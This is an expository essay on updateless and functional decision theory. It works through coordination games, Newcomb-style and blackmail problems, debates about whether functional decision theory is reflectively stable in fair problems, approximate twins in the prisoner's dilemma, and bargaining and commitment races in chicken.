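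In reply, another participant argued that problems of coordination, amnesia and prediction are all the same. In the coordination problem, two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and each gets $100 if they press different buttons. In the amnesia problem, one person wakes up in the two rooms on consecutive days, with no memory of the day before, and gets $100 if she presses different buttons. In the prediction problem, she wakes up only once, and a predictor pays her $100 if she would have pressed the other button in the other room. The policy "A in the red room, B in the blue room" wins the $100 in every case.

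Marschak and Radner had noticed part of this. Brandenburger and La Mura (2011), in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals*, credit them with observing that a team whose members can't communicate is formally equivalent to one agent with a limited memory. In the paper's opening example, two people must carry out the two steps of a task in order, but neither knows whether she is acting first or second. Doing the steps correctly pays 4, doing the first step twice pays 1, and starting with the second step pays 0. If both always do the first step, they get 1. If each does it with probability ⅔, they get ⅔ × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) = 4/3 on average. A single person who forgets whether she has already acted has the same options and payoffs. If the two people knew their places in the order, each could do the matching step, and they would get 4.

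So Soares's weaker claim is plausible, but only if "several agents" includes one person on different days, or in situations that a predictor imagines. *UDT1.01* treats the agent in each possible situation as a separate player. If a predictor considers four situations with two actions in each, she can attach a different payoff to each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and choosing well in one situation may depend on the choices in all the others. These players have the same utility function only because UDT evaluates their actions from the agent's perspective before she observes anything. If each player counted only what happens in her own situation, they would have different utility functions.

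Comparing whole policies also takes a lot of computation. *UDT1.01* estimates that with |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions at each of n steps, there are about |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies to check. With two observations and two actions, that is about 2³² policies (more than four billion) for five steps and about 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) for ten. Varaiya noted a milder form of this problem in 1972, when he wrote that computing an optimal rule seemed to take considerably more effort for a team than for a single decision-maker.

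### Reaching an equilibrium and choosing one

Another forum exchange was about what Dai's repair adds. One participant saw it as a way to select among equilibria, since the best policy is always an equilibrium. Another disagreed and offered two games.

In the first game, Alice and Bob each have two buttons. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. UDT1 can find the better of the two equilibria because, if Alice and Bob run the same algorithm on the same observation, its output determines which button both press.

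In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so there is only one equilibrium. But the participant had in mind a strict version of UDT1, which looks for proofs of the form "if every instance that observes X takes action A, the payoff is P." A player told to press button 1 can't easily prove such a statement, because her payoff also depends on a player who may have been told something different. UDT1.1 can prove that the policy "press the button you are told to press" pays $500. The participant concluded that the repair makes more equilibria reachable but does not select among them.

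The first participant was not convinced that UDT1 would fail here. An agent using UDT1 should obey unless it assumes that obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. If it assumed that the other player always did the opposite, both options would be worth $100 and it would have no reason to obey. The proof-based version avoids such assumptions, but as a result it gives no recommendation when it can't find a proof.

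In McAllister's formulation, UDT1.1 chooses between equilibria when their payoffs differ. It ranks matching on S, worth 10, above matching on T, worth 1. In Dai's own game the two equilibria are worth the same, so the choice depends on whatever tie-breaking rule the copies share.

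## The 2017 claim that functional decision theory is stable in fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares give FDT a formula that compares single actions, and they set it beside a formula for CDT:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | the agent's beliefs, as probabilities |
| G | a graph of what depends on what |
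| x | what the agent has observed |
| a | one of the actions open to her |
| Act | her physical action |
| V | the utility of the outcome |
| E | the expected value, given whatever stands to the right of the bar |
| argmaxₐ | the action for which that expected value is highest |
| do | an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value |
| Obs = x | counting only the cases in which she observes x |

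Under both formulas, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The formulas differ in which variable she sets when she imagines acting and in how she uses her observation.

### Which variable the agent sets

Yudkowsky and Soares name their CDT agent Carl and their FDT agent Fiona. Both use the do operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's graphs, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In Carl's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from his predisposition to both his act and the prediction. To evaluate taking one box, he removes the arrow leading to his act, sets the act to "one box", and updates only what the act affects. The act doesn't affect the prediction, so the chance that the opaque box is full stays the same.

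Carl cuts the arrow because an act he sets by hand is no evidence about its usual causes. A low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm because air pressure moves the needle. If someone pushes the needle down with a finger, the reading is no longer evidence about the weather. If Carl left the arrow in place, he would reason from his act back to his predisposition and from there to the box, as an EDT agent does.

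Fiona's graph has a variable for the output of her decision function in place of the predisposition in Carl's graph. Arrows run from this variable to her act and to the prediction, so when she sets it, both change.

Other things correlated with her act stay as they were. In the case of the investor who receives a message asking for $100 million, the message's arrival depends on what the investor would do, but the scandal does not. An FDT investor therefore imagines that refusing changes its chance of getting the message but leaves the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, so it refuses. A CDT investor also refuses, but it imagines that the message would have arrived whatever it did. If the researcher is a perfect predictor, the CDT investor is imagining a case in which she made a mistake.

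FDT(P, G, x) appears twice in the second formula. On the left it is the action Fiona will take, and inside the do operator it is a variable in her model that stands for that action before she knows what it is. Yudkowsky and Soares say this circularity is harmless. Fiona can try out values for the variable without knowing the right one, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

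But Fiona can't derive the graph's arrows from the formula, so she has to start with a graph that already shows what depends on her decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) adds that a full version of FDT would need a notion of how similar two algorithms are.

### What an observation changes

When Carl observes x, he conditions on it, so he discards every possibility in which he would have observed something else. Fiona's formula has no "Obs = x". Her observation appears only in the name of the variable she sets, which is FDT(P, G, x) if she sees x and FDT(P, G, y) if she sees y. She never discards the possibility that she would have seen something else, even when she can see that it is false.

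The Newcomb problem with transparent boxes shows how much depends on this. Fiona sees that both boxes are full, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the second one were empty. Her formula gives

- leaving the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000
- taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000

With q = 1 these come to $990,010 and $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000. If she had also conditioned on seeing two full boxes, taking both would have come to $1,000 more than leaving it. Yudkowsky and Soares include "Obs = full" in their formula for this problem but leave it out of their calculation, so its inclusion in the formula is presumably a slip.

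Fiona holds q fixed throughout. What she would do on seeing an empty box is a separate variable, FDT(P, G, empty), and setting FDT(P, G, full) does not change it. This is action-level choice, so two copies who have learned different roles do not automatically choose for each other.

A difference in preferences has the same effect as a difference in observations. To formalise the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1. Fiona doesn't know which preferences she has, so her graph contains one variable for each set of preferences. If she has the lesion, she sets only the variable for people who like smoking, holds the other fixed, and finds that smoking is better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that she has the lesion. So two agents who follow FDT with the same evidence can still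 set different variables because their preferences differ.

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes let separate variables change together. In one of their examples, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to Fiona and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. They think Fiona should go today because, if the two decisions don't differ in any relevant way, she should expect to go next week if and only if she goes today. Her input next week will be different, if only because the date has changed, so someone has to judge that the difference is irrelevant and draw the graph accordingly. That judgement is easy for dates but much harder for roles with different payoffs.

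An anonymous correspondent raised a related difficulty in an exchange with Soares published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Two copies of an algorithm may receive private information after they split, and each then has to estimate what the other has learned. Soares replied that each can model the other as a program with a random element, though this can lead to a loop in which A models B modelling A. A device called a reflective oracle can avoid the loop and give the programs consistent beliefs about each other. In games that ordinary game theory covers, these beliefs correspond to Nash equilibria. However, the published method combines the oracle with CDT, because nobody has a general procedure for working out what would follow if a function had a different output. The oracle determines what each copy should believe about the other, but not what each should suppose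 about the other when considering a different choice.

### The blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares use a problem called mechanical blackmail, a variant of Soares and Fallenstein's virus case, to test whether Fiona would abandon FDT. A blackmailer has a secret whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that sends the agent a letter and then publishes the secret unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

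Carl receives the letter and conditions on it. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000, so he pays. An EDT agent pays too, and the blackmailer can foresee both decisions.

Fiona sets the variable FDT(P, G, letter), which has an arrow to the blackmailer's prediction. If its value is "pay", the blackmailer sends the letter and Fiona loses $1,000. If its value is "refuse", the blackmailer sends the letter only by mistake, with probability e. Refusing has an expected cost of e × $1,000,000, so it is better than paying if e is below 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1%.

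| Chance that a refuser gets the letter | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of paying | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | refusing |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | refusing |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refusing |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | paying |

The paper correctly concludes that Fiona refuses if the chance of error is 0.09%. It then has her pay if the chance is "0.011%". This must be a misprint, most likely for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing costs only $110. The calculation also assumes that an agent who would pay always gets the letter. If the blackmailer makes mistakes in both directions equally often, the threshold falls very slightly, to 1/1001.

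Suppose a million agents face this blackmailer, and she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay in 0.09% of cases. If they all pay, they lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. If they all refuse, 900 of them still get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $900 million in total. Refusing costs the group less, but each of those 900 could have saved $999,000 by paying. Under FDT, they refuse even though they know the blackmailer has misjudged them.

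With a perfect predictor, no refuser ever gets the letter. Soares argues in the MIRI exchange that it still makes sense to ask what she should do with it, because a predictor has to imagine the agent in a situation to find out what she would do there. He writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that by refusing in the imagined situation, the agent ensures that the real one never arises.

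Now suppose that Fiona has the letter and could follow CDT for a day. As a CDT agent she would pay, which looks like a saving of $999,000. But her decision to switch would itself be a response to the letter, and the blackmailer predicts her response to the letter. When Fiona imagines switching, she therefore imagines being an agent whom the blackmailer can safely threaten. At an error rate of 0.09%, the two theories value the procedures as follows:

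| Theory and time of evaluation | A procedure that pays | A procedure that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, before the prediction | −$1,000 | −$900 |
| CDT, holding the letter | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| FDT, before the prediction | −$1,000 | −$900 |
| FDT, holding the letter | −$1,000 | −$900 |

Following CDT means paying, while following FDT means refusing. Before the letter arrives, both theories recommend refusing, so Carl would spend up to $100 on a device that forced him to refuse. After it arrives, each theory ranks itself first. FDT's advantage in this case is that its ranking doesn't change.

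That advantage won't persuade someone who already accepts CDT and has received the letter. Soares's correspondent argued that FDT is best beforehand, but that a person who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she knows. Soares accepts that CDT is internally consistent, and that no argument could make a true CDT agent want to drop it for problems that began in her past. He addresses people who have not yet settled on a theory and might count CDT's vulnerability to blackmail against it.

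### What the paper claims

After the blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares write, without offering a proof, that FDT "is, so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". They call a theory "reflectively stable" if it endorses itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares do have a general reason to expect FDT to be stable in fair problems. In their view, FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act, so they don't need a binding device. The paper's example, which comes from Parfit, is a driver who finds an agent dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he believes her promise to pay him $1,000 there, and he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents have no reason to pay. They know this in advance, so they can't make the promise honestly, and the driver leaves them behind. The paper cites a 2014 thesis by Daniel Hintze for this analysis.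 If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a disposition to pay has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and a disposition not to pay has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Fiona, the paper's FDT agent, pays when she reaches the city, without having bound herself to do so.

In the desert and blackmail cases, the outcome depends on a single response. The driver wants to know what Fiona would do in the city, and the blackmailer wants to know what she would do with the letter. Fiona controls that response and chooses the one she would have chosen in advance. If the outcome depends on two responses, and each copy of Fiona chooses only one, she can no longer be sure of acting as she would have precommitted to act. The guard and inmate game, which the LessWrong essay presents as a refutation of the claim, has this structure.

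The paper's second claim is about results and is easy to confuse with the first. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. But an agent could in principle do better than the followers of every rival theory and still rank one of those theories above its own, if it overestimated how well that rival would do. Yudkowsky (2010) had also claimed, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate followers of FDT's predecessor on a large class of problems, but this doesn't settle whether that theory endorses itself.

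The policy-level version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, complicates the claim further. A footnote describes how it works: the agent intervenes on a variable FDT(–), whose value is a whole policy, and then applies the policy to what she has observed. In the notation of the earlier formulas, this would be

f* = argmax_f E(V | do(FDT(–) = f))

and an agent who observes x does f*(x).

In the blackmail case the two versions agree, because the agent has nothing to decide if no letter comes. They can differ when copies have different roles. Under the printed formula, one copy sets FDT(P, G, guard) and the other sets FDT(P, G, inmate). Under the policy-level version, two copies with the same beliefs and preferences both set FDT(–). So FDT could be stable under only one of the versions, and a counterexample to the printed formula might not affect the policy-level version, which the formula's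 authors prefer.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. The first condition excludes cases where someone has deceived her. If she thinks she is playing checkers but the game is really chess, her loss is not evidence about her decision theory.

The second condition excludes payments for following a particular theory. "Alphabetical decision theory", which would recommend whichever action comes first in the alphabet, is a terrible theory, but its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. The condition also excludes payments for what the agent would do in some other problem, as when the donor rewards people for being two-boxers.

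Without a restriction of this kind, hardly any theory would endorse itself. Suppose that switching from a theory T to a rival R would lose the agent L by T's own estimate, and that someone offers a bounty B to any agent who is not running T tomorrow. If T treats the bounty like any other benefit, the value of switching is B − L, and T recommends switching whenever B is greater than L. When the rival was the table of CDT's own recommendations, L was zero, so a dollar was enough. A theory can avoid this only by ignoring the bounty, for example with a rule that an agent must never change her decision procedure. A theory with that rule would endorse itself in every problem, but nobody would count that in its favour.

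FDT agents respond to some bounties for abandoning their theory that CDT agents ignore. Suppose a sponsor studies an agent's code on Sunday, and on Wednesday pays her if he predicted on Sunday that she would drop her theory by Tuesday. On Monday, a CDT agent treats the prediction as settled and sees nothing to gain by switching. An FDT agent treats it as depending on her decision. That reasoning protects her from blackmailers, but here it leads her to drop FDT to get the money.

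Defenders of CDT have also complained of unfairness. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later Lewis, argued that Newcomb's problem punishes people for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent takes one box, as long as she does so predictably. In the MIRI exchange, Soares adds that if it is unfair to blame CDT for a choice in Newcomb's problem, it is hard to see how anyone could criticise any agent for any choice, since she could always say that she was at the mercy of her decision theory. He also says that games that reward people for following FDT can't help us choose between theories, because anyone can construct a matching game that rewards following CDT or EDT.

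This reply depends on a distinction between an agent's acts, which are up to her, and her decision procedure, which may not be. But a test of self-endorsement lets her choose her procedure too. If installing a new procedure is an available act, then a sponsor who pays her to install it is paying for an act, and the informal definition seems to count the problem as fair. FDT would then fail to endorse itself in a fair problem for the trivial reason that someone offered the agent a bribe to switch. The claim is more plausible if "fair" describes the problems that the chosen procedure will later face. On that reading, an agent picks a procedure knowing that others will respond to what it does, or to what they predict it will do, and never to which theory it is.

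### Acting differently from Fiona

Even that reading leaves a difficult case, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Suppose there are two buttons, and the organiser fines a player $100 for pressing the one the copy presses. If Carl can work out that the copy will press the left button, he presses the right one and pays nothing. But the copy knows what Fiona knows and does what she does, so when she imagines pressing either button, she imagines the copy pressing it too. She always pays the fine unless she has a source of randomness that the copy doesn't share.

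The organiser fines Carl and Fiona for the same thing and never asks which theory they follow, so the game looks fair on the informal definition. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result in this game with Carl's result in a game where the organiser has a copy of Carl. Carl and Fiona each always lose to their own copy, so neither theory does better.

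The obvious way to make the game fair is to replace the copy of Fiona with a copy of whoever is playing. The result closely resembles Death in Damascus, an old problem that Soares and Levinstein discuss. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She values her life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. The problem doesn't single out any theory, and she dies whichever one she follows, but an FDT agent stays put and saves the dollar. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so if she is sure that she will stay, she would rather flee, and if she is sure that she will flee, she would rather stay. On one account of CDT, she settles at a 50.05% chance of staying, and so wastes the dollar almost half the time.

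Yudkowsky and Soares say it remains unclear how to make this kind of replacement in general. One difficulty is that "act differently from Fiona" and "act differently from yourself" are the same game when Fiona is the player, and differ only when someone else plays. So to tell whether a problem is fair, we have to know how it would change with the player, and a description of what one agent faces doesn't include that.

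A definition of fairness also can't simply ban copies of Fiona from the game. That would exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma when she plays it, and any ordinary situation where other people happen to reason as she does. Suppose a thousand FDT drivers with the same information must choose between two equally good roads. If they can't randomise, they all take the same one, and a single CDT driver who foresees this has the other to herself. The FDT drivers are in the same position as Fiona with her two buttons, even though nobody designed the roads to punish FDT.

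Forum writers had studied such games before 2017 as "evil" decision problems, and *A primer on provability logic* lists a post about them from January 2015. The payoffs in an evil problem are set by first computing what a given theory would do in that same problem. A player who does the same gets the second-best outcome, and a player who does anything else gets the best. The payoff depends only on the player's action, and any theory that always settles on a definite action has its own evil problem. So if "fair" means only that the payoff depends on the action, no such theory can do best in every fair problem.

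Yudkowsky and Soares would like a simple formal criterion for fairness, so that people could test their claims about FDT more systematically. Until there is one, a defender of FDT can respond to a counterexample by calling the problem unfair, and a critic has no agreed standard for showing that it is fair.

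## Opponents with other procedures or other aims

The twins in the 2017 paper are exact copies of each other, but real opponents almost never are. Two agents may both try to follow FDT but use different shortcuts to work out what it recommends, or they may follow it equally well but want different things. In either case, an agent who imagines choosing differently may have no reason to imagine the other player's choice changing too.

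### Two approximations of one theory

Sylvester Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that two agents who each approximate FDT will defect against each other. He assumes that both choose whole policies, so the trouble doesn't come from their having different information. He distinguishes two versions of such a theory:

UCDT(s) = argmax_π Σ_o U(o) × P(UCDT(s) = π □→ o)

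UEDT(s) = argmax_π Σ_o U(o) × P(o | UEDT(s) = π)

Here s is the agent's situation, π is a policy, o is an outcome, and U(o) is its utility. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". Under UCDT, the interventional version, the agent sets the output of her procedure to π, as an FDT agent does, and holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on that output. Under UEDT, the conditional version, she supposes she has learned that the output is π and updates her other beliefs accordingly, including her beliefs about what similar procedures would output.

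The conditional version is close to what Dai had in mind. According to the LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, UDT moved toward EDT while timeless decision theory stayed closer to CDT. The page quotes Soares's recollection that Dai doesn't accept FDT's causal graphs and hopes instead for a method based on conditioning.

For perfect twins, Kollin draws a graph with one node for the theory and an arrow from it to each player's act. The node stands for a table of what the theory recommends in every situation. An agent who sets the node changes both acts, so she cooperates.

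Real agents have limited computing power, so they estimate expected utilities from samples or use rules of thumb when a plan is too long to work out. In Kollin's graph for two such agents, arrows run from the ideal theory to each player's separate approximation of it, and from each approximation to that player's act. An agent who sets the output of her own approximation cuts the arrow leading into it. That arrow is part of the only path connecting her to her opponent, so she imagines his act staying the same. Defecting then earns her an extra $1,000 whatever he does, so the interventional version recommends it.

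Under the conditional version, her act is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what her opponent will do. Suppose each player's approximation matches the ideal recommendation 90% of the time, with independent errors, and she thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. If she cooperates, the chance that he does too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If she defects, the chance that he cooperates is 18%. With the payoffs from 2017, the expected value of cooperating is $820,000 and that of defecting is $181,000.

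This works only if she doesn't already know whatever explains the correlation. If she is certain of the ideal recommendation, her own act tells her nothing more about her opponent:

| Her confidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating | Conditional version: cooperate / defect | Interventional version: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $820,000 / $181,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| 99% | $899,103 / $834,333 | $892,000 / $893,000 |
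| 100% | $900,000 / $901,000 | $900,000 / $901,000 |

With these payoffs, a 1% doubt is enough to make her cooperate. But against a merely similar opponent, she cooperates only while she has some doubt about what her theory recommends. Kollin also warns that agents with very little computing power may not notice the correlation.

Two agents can have this problem even if both follow FDT perfectly. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent imagines changing the recommendation only for agents with exactly her prior beliefs, graph and observations, so two agents whose prior probabilities differ very slightly set different variables. Soares and Levinstein nevertheless describe an FDT agent cooperating with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm, and Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough.

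### How exact the match has to be

One reply is that the two approximations might happen to be the same. Kollin answers that a theory can be approximated in so many ways, perhaps infinitely many, that the chance of this is too small to matter. Whether it is too small depends on the payoffs. Let s be the probability that both players compute exactly the same function, and suppose that otherwise the opponent's choice is independent of the agent's. With the 2017 payoffs, cooperating gains the agent an expected s × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she should cooperate if s is above 0.1%. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, s has to be above 50%. Kollin's answer is therefore convincing for ordinary stakes, but less so when the opponent's cooperation is worth a thousand times what the agent gains by defecting.

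The players might also follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems and approximate it only in hard ones. If the prisoner's dilemma counts as easy for both, they share a node and can cooperate. Kollin objects that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place, since tables that differ in a single entry are different tables. An agent with more computing power would probably follow the ideal theory in more situations. He considers giving each situation its own node, but doubts that this works if situations vary continuously or if the agents can't fully describe them.

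That objection depends on treating the whole table as one node. The 2017 formula sets a single variable, FDT(P, G, x), so a disagreement about some unrelated problem shouldn't matter. A reader of Kollin's essay complained more broadly that Kollin takes the rules for such nodes too seriously. On this view, people add logical nodes to a causal model because the nodes help predict what happens when someone makes a decision, and different agents can reasonably draw them differently. Two makes of calculator may add with different circuits, yet anyone would use one node for the sum. It is less obvious how to do this for two decision procedures that make different mistakes.

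Kollin thinks shared conventions about how to approximate a theory wouldn't help the interventional version either, because they would have to be implausibly precise to make the two functions identical, whereas any increase in similarity helps the conditional version. He is less confident about agents that start from a few simple principles and improve themselves over time, because two such agents might end up so different that even the conditional version wouldn't have them cooperate.

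Lukas Finnveden suggested that, because both approximations derive from the same ideal, each agent could imagine that she *is* the ideal theory, so that her choice partly determines her opponent's. Kollin thinks this fails when both players do it. Each expects the other to imagine a game between two ideal agents and therefore to cooperate, so each defects. But he is unsure whether the dependence in this model is real or the agents only pretend it exists, and says the idea needs a formal treatment.

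Cooperation is easier if one procedure derives from the other. If the second player's approximation takes the first player's recommendation and adds some noise, an arrow runs from the first player's decision to the second's, and the first has a reason to cooperate even under the interventional version. The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is just a good psychologist might compute a different function from the agent's, and FDT might then recommend taking both boxes. If she simulates the agent, or approximates the agent's own approximation, her prediction depends on the agent's decision, and FDT recommends taking one box.

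### Whether an FDT agent would switch

Even if Kollin is right that two conditional agents do better against each other than two interventional ones, an interventional agent wouldn't necessarily want to become a conditional one. Suppose she is about to meet an opponent whose procedure is already settled, and who will cooperate with probability p. By her own calculation, keeping her procedure and defecting is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, while switching and cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, so she keeps FDT. Her choice is the same if her opponent is considering the same switch, because he is using a different approximation to decide.

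The answer changes if her choice comes before the opponent's procedure exists. Suppose an engineer will build two simplified versions of her design tomorrow, using different shortcuts, to play each other for the usual payoffs. She cares only about one version's payoff. Each version follows the design's ideal recommendation 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Design she leaves to the engineer | Ideal recommendation | Expected payoff |
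|---|---|---|
| Interventional version | defect | $100,900 |
| Conditional version | cooperate | $900,100 |

Her choice now affects both players, so FDT recommends leaving the conditional design. FDT's own calculation therefore shows that it does not meet the definition of self-endorsement, for much the same reason that a CDT agent rewrites itself before an experimenter copies it. The result assumes that Kollin's graph is correct and that the conditional versions remain unsure enough about the ideal recommendation that they cooperate.

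It also doesn't show that the conditional version is the best replacement. She could keep FDT and add an instruction to cooperate with anything built from the same design, which would earn the same $900,100. The conditional version may also do worse in other problems. Kollin mentions Troll Bridge, a logical analogue of the smoking lesion problem, where people usually think the interventional version gives the right answer, though he finds it unclear what to conclude from it.

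Kollin thinks each version of FDT is correct by its own standard and that there is no neutral measure of performance to decide between them. He assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent. Someone who doesn't share that assumption can accept his graphs and still defect.

### Players who want different things

Similarity helps less when the players have different preferences, and Dai's 2010 repair of UDT did not cover that case. He had hoped that agents pursuing their own aims would reach an outcome that was good and fair for everyone if they considered the logical correlations between their choices. But considering these correlations had not been enough to get $10 for two copies with identical preferences, so he now suspected that this approach could not solve the general problem. He suggested working from the top down instead, by specifying a fair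 way to merge the agents' preferences and, at the same time, finding a way to get the agents to join.

UDT1.1 solves the problem for copies because they all rank the policies in the same order. If Alice ranks one policy first and Bob ranks another first, running the same search doesn't determine which one they should carry out.

Another LessWrong participant claimed that forum members knew how to build agents that cooperate and share the gains fairly in only two kinds of game, symmetric games and games with transferable utility. In symmetric games, the players use the best arrangement that treats them alike, such as tossing a shared coin to decide what each does, provided neither gains by ignoring it. In games with transferable utility, players can compensate each other with something they value equally.

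For games with payments, the participant proposed the Shapley value, which gives each player her average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join the group. With two players, each gets what she could secure alone plus half of what they gain by joining. If Alice could secure 1 alone, Bob could secure 3, and together they could make 6, they would gain 2 by joining, so Alice would get 2 and Bob would get 4.

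Without payments, the players' utilities have no common scale. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten does not change his preferences, but a rule that maximises the sum of utilities would then almost always favour him. The participant doubted that any decision theory for a single player could settle such games, because they often have several equilibria and nothing in the game selects one.

Someone else answered the claim about two kinds of game by proposing the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get if talks broke down. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same agreement is chosen. The participant asked how to choose the breakdown outcome when a game has several equilibria, and conceded the point after learning that Nash had dealt with this for two players by including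 their threats. With more players the solution becomes much more complicated, because somebody has to decide how much weight each possible coalition gets.

Nash's solution doesn't remove Dai's difficulty, though. The proposal allowed the players to communicate through an arbiter and to use random numbers they both trust. The solution also identifies an outcome for players who have agreed to use it, but Dai still needed a reason for each player to agree.

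### A game of chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent's payoff is listed first. The agent does better to go straight if the opponent swerves and to swerve if the opponent goes straight. Exact twins with the same information both swerve under FDT and get 3 each. Two CDT players who can't predict each other may settle into an equilibrium in which each goes straight two thirds of the time and earns 5/3 on average.

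With a trusted coin to decide who goes straight, the players can divide 6 in any way from (5, 1) to (1, 5). If they crash when talks fail, Nash's bargaining solution gives them 3 each. Suppose instead that when talks fail, the agent would always go straight and her opponent would swerve only half the time. Failed talks are then worth 2.5 to her and 0.5 to him, and the solution shifts to 4 for her and 2 for him. Each player therefore has an incentive to look more stubborn than the other before talks begin.

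The same incentive affects which procedure is worth adopting. Consider one opponent who predicts the agent's act and makes his own best response, and another who has already committed himself to going straight:

| Her procedure | Against the predictor | Against the committed driver | Against a copy of herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always swerve | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Go straight unless the opponent has already committed himself | 5 | 1 | 0 |

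If a fraction r of her opponents are predictors and the rest have committed themselves, always going straight has an expected payoff of 5r and always swerving has a payoff of 1, so going straight is better when r is above 20%. The flexible procedure has an expected payoff of 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r, which is higher than either whenever both kinds of opponent exist.

But that calculation holds r fixed. Once predictors learn that the agent yields to anyone who has committed to going straight, they can earn 5 instead of 1 by committing first. If they all do, r falls to zero and the flexible procedure earns the agent only 1. An agent who always goes straight gives them no such reason to commit, because they would crash if they did.

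Her opponent can reason in the same way. If both commit to going straight, they each get 0. If only one commits, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If neither commits and they negotiate, suppose they each get 3. These are the payoffs of the original game, so deciding whether to commit is another game of chicken, played earlier. Forum writers call this contest a commitment race. Each player wants to commit before the other does, and so before she has learned much about him.

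FDT gives clear advice when only one player predicts the other. If the agent's opponent predicts her and responds, she imagines him swerving when she goes straight, so she goes straight and earns 5. She doesn't need a more stubborn procedure. If he has committed to going straight regardless of what she would do, she swerves. If he committed only because he expected her to yield, she is in the position of someone receiving a blackmail letter, and refusing to yield may be better.

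Suppose a fraction h of drivers commit themselves blindly. The others commit only if they expect her to yield, and otherwise negotiate for 3 each. A policy of yielding earns her 1 and a policy of refusing earns her 3 × (1 − h), so refusing is better if h is below two thirds.

Two FDT agents with opposed interests can each believe that the other's plan depends on their own. A graph of these beliefs contains a loop, and the 2017 formula doesn't specify how to intervene in one. UDT has a similar difficulty. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT agent should act as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. In chicken, both players would have wanted to commit first, but only one of them can.

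Self-endorsement depends on how V_T(T) compares with V_T(R) for each available procedure R. In a game like this, the agent can't determine either value without predicting how other players will respond to each procedure. Two FDT agents could agree on every payoff and still disagree about whether to keep FDT, if one expects stubbornness to make opponents yield and the other expects it to make them stubborn too.

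### Theories competing in a population

One way to account for other players' responses is to have many agents play each other repeatedly and see which become more common. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) set FDT agents against CDT agents and agents with fixed behaviour. Topper also applied FDT to several classical games and concluded that its potential for superiority is robust. The paper's examples include twins whose choices match 80% of the time. Treating that correlation as one an FDT agent can rely on requires an assumption that Kollin later disputed.

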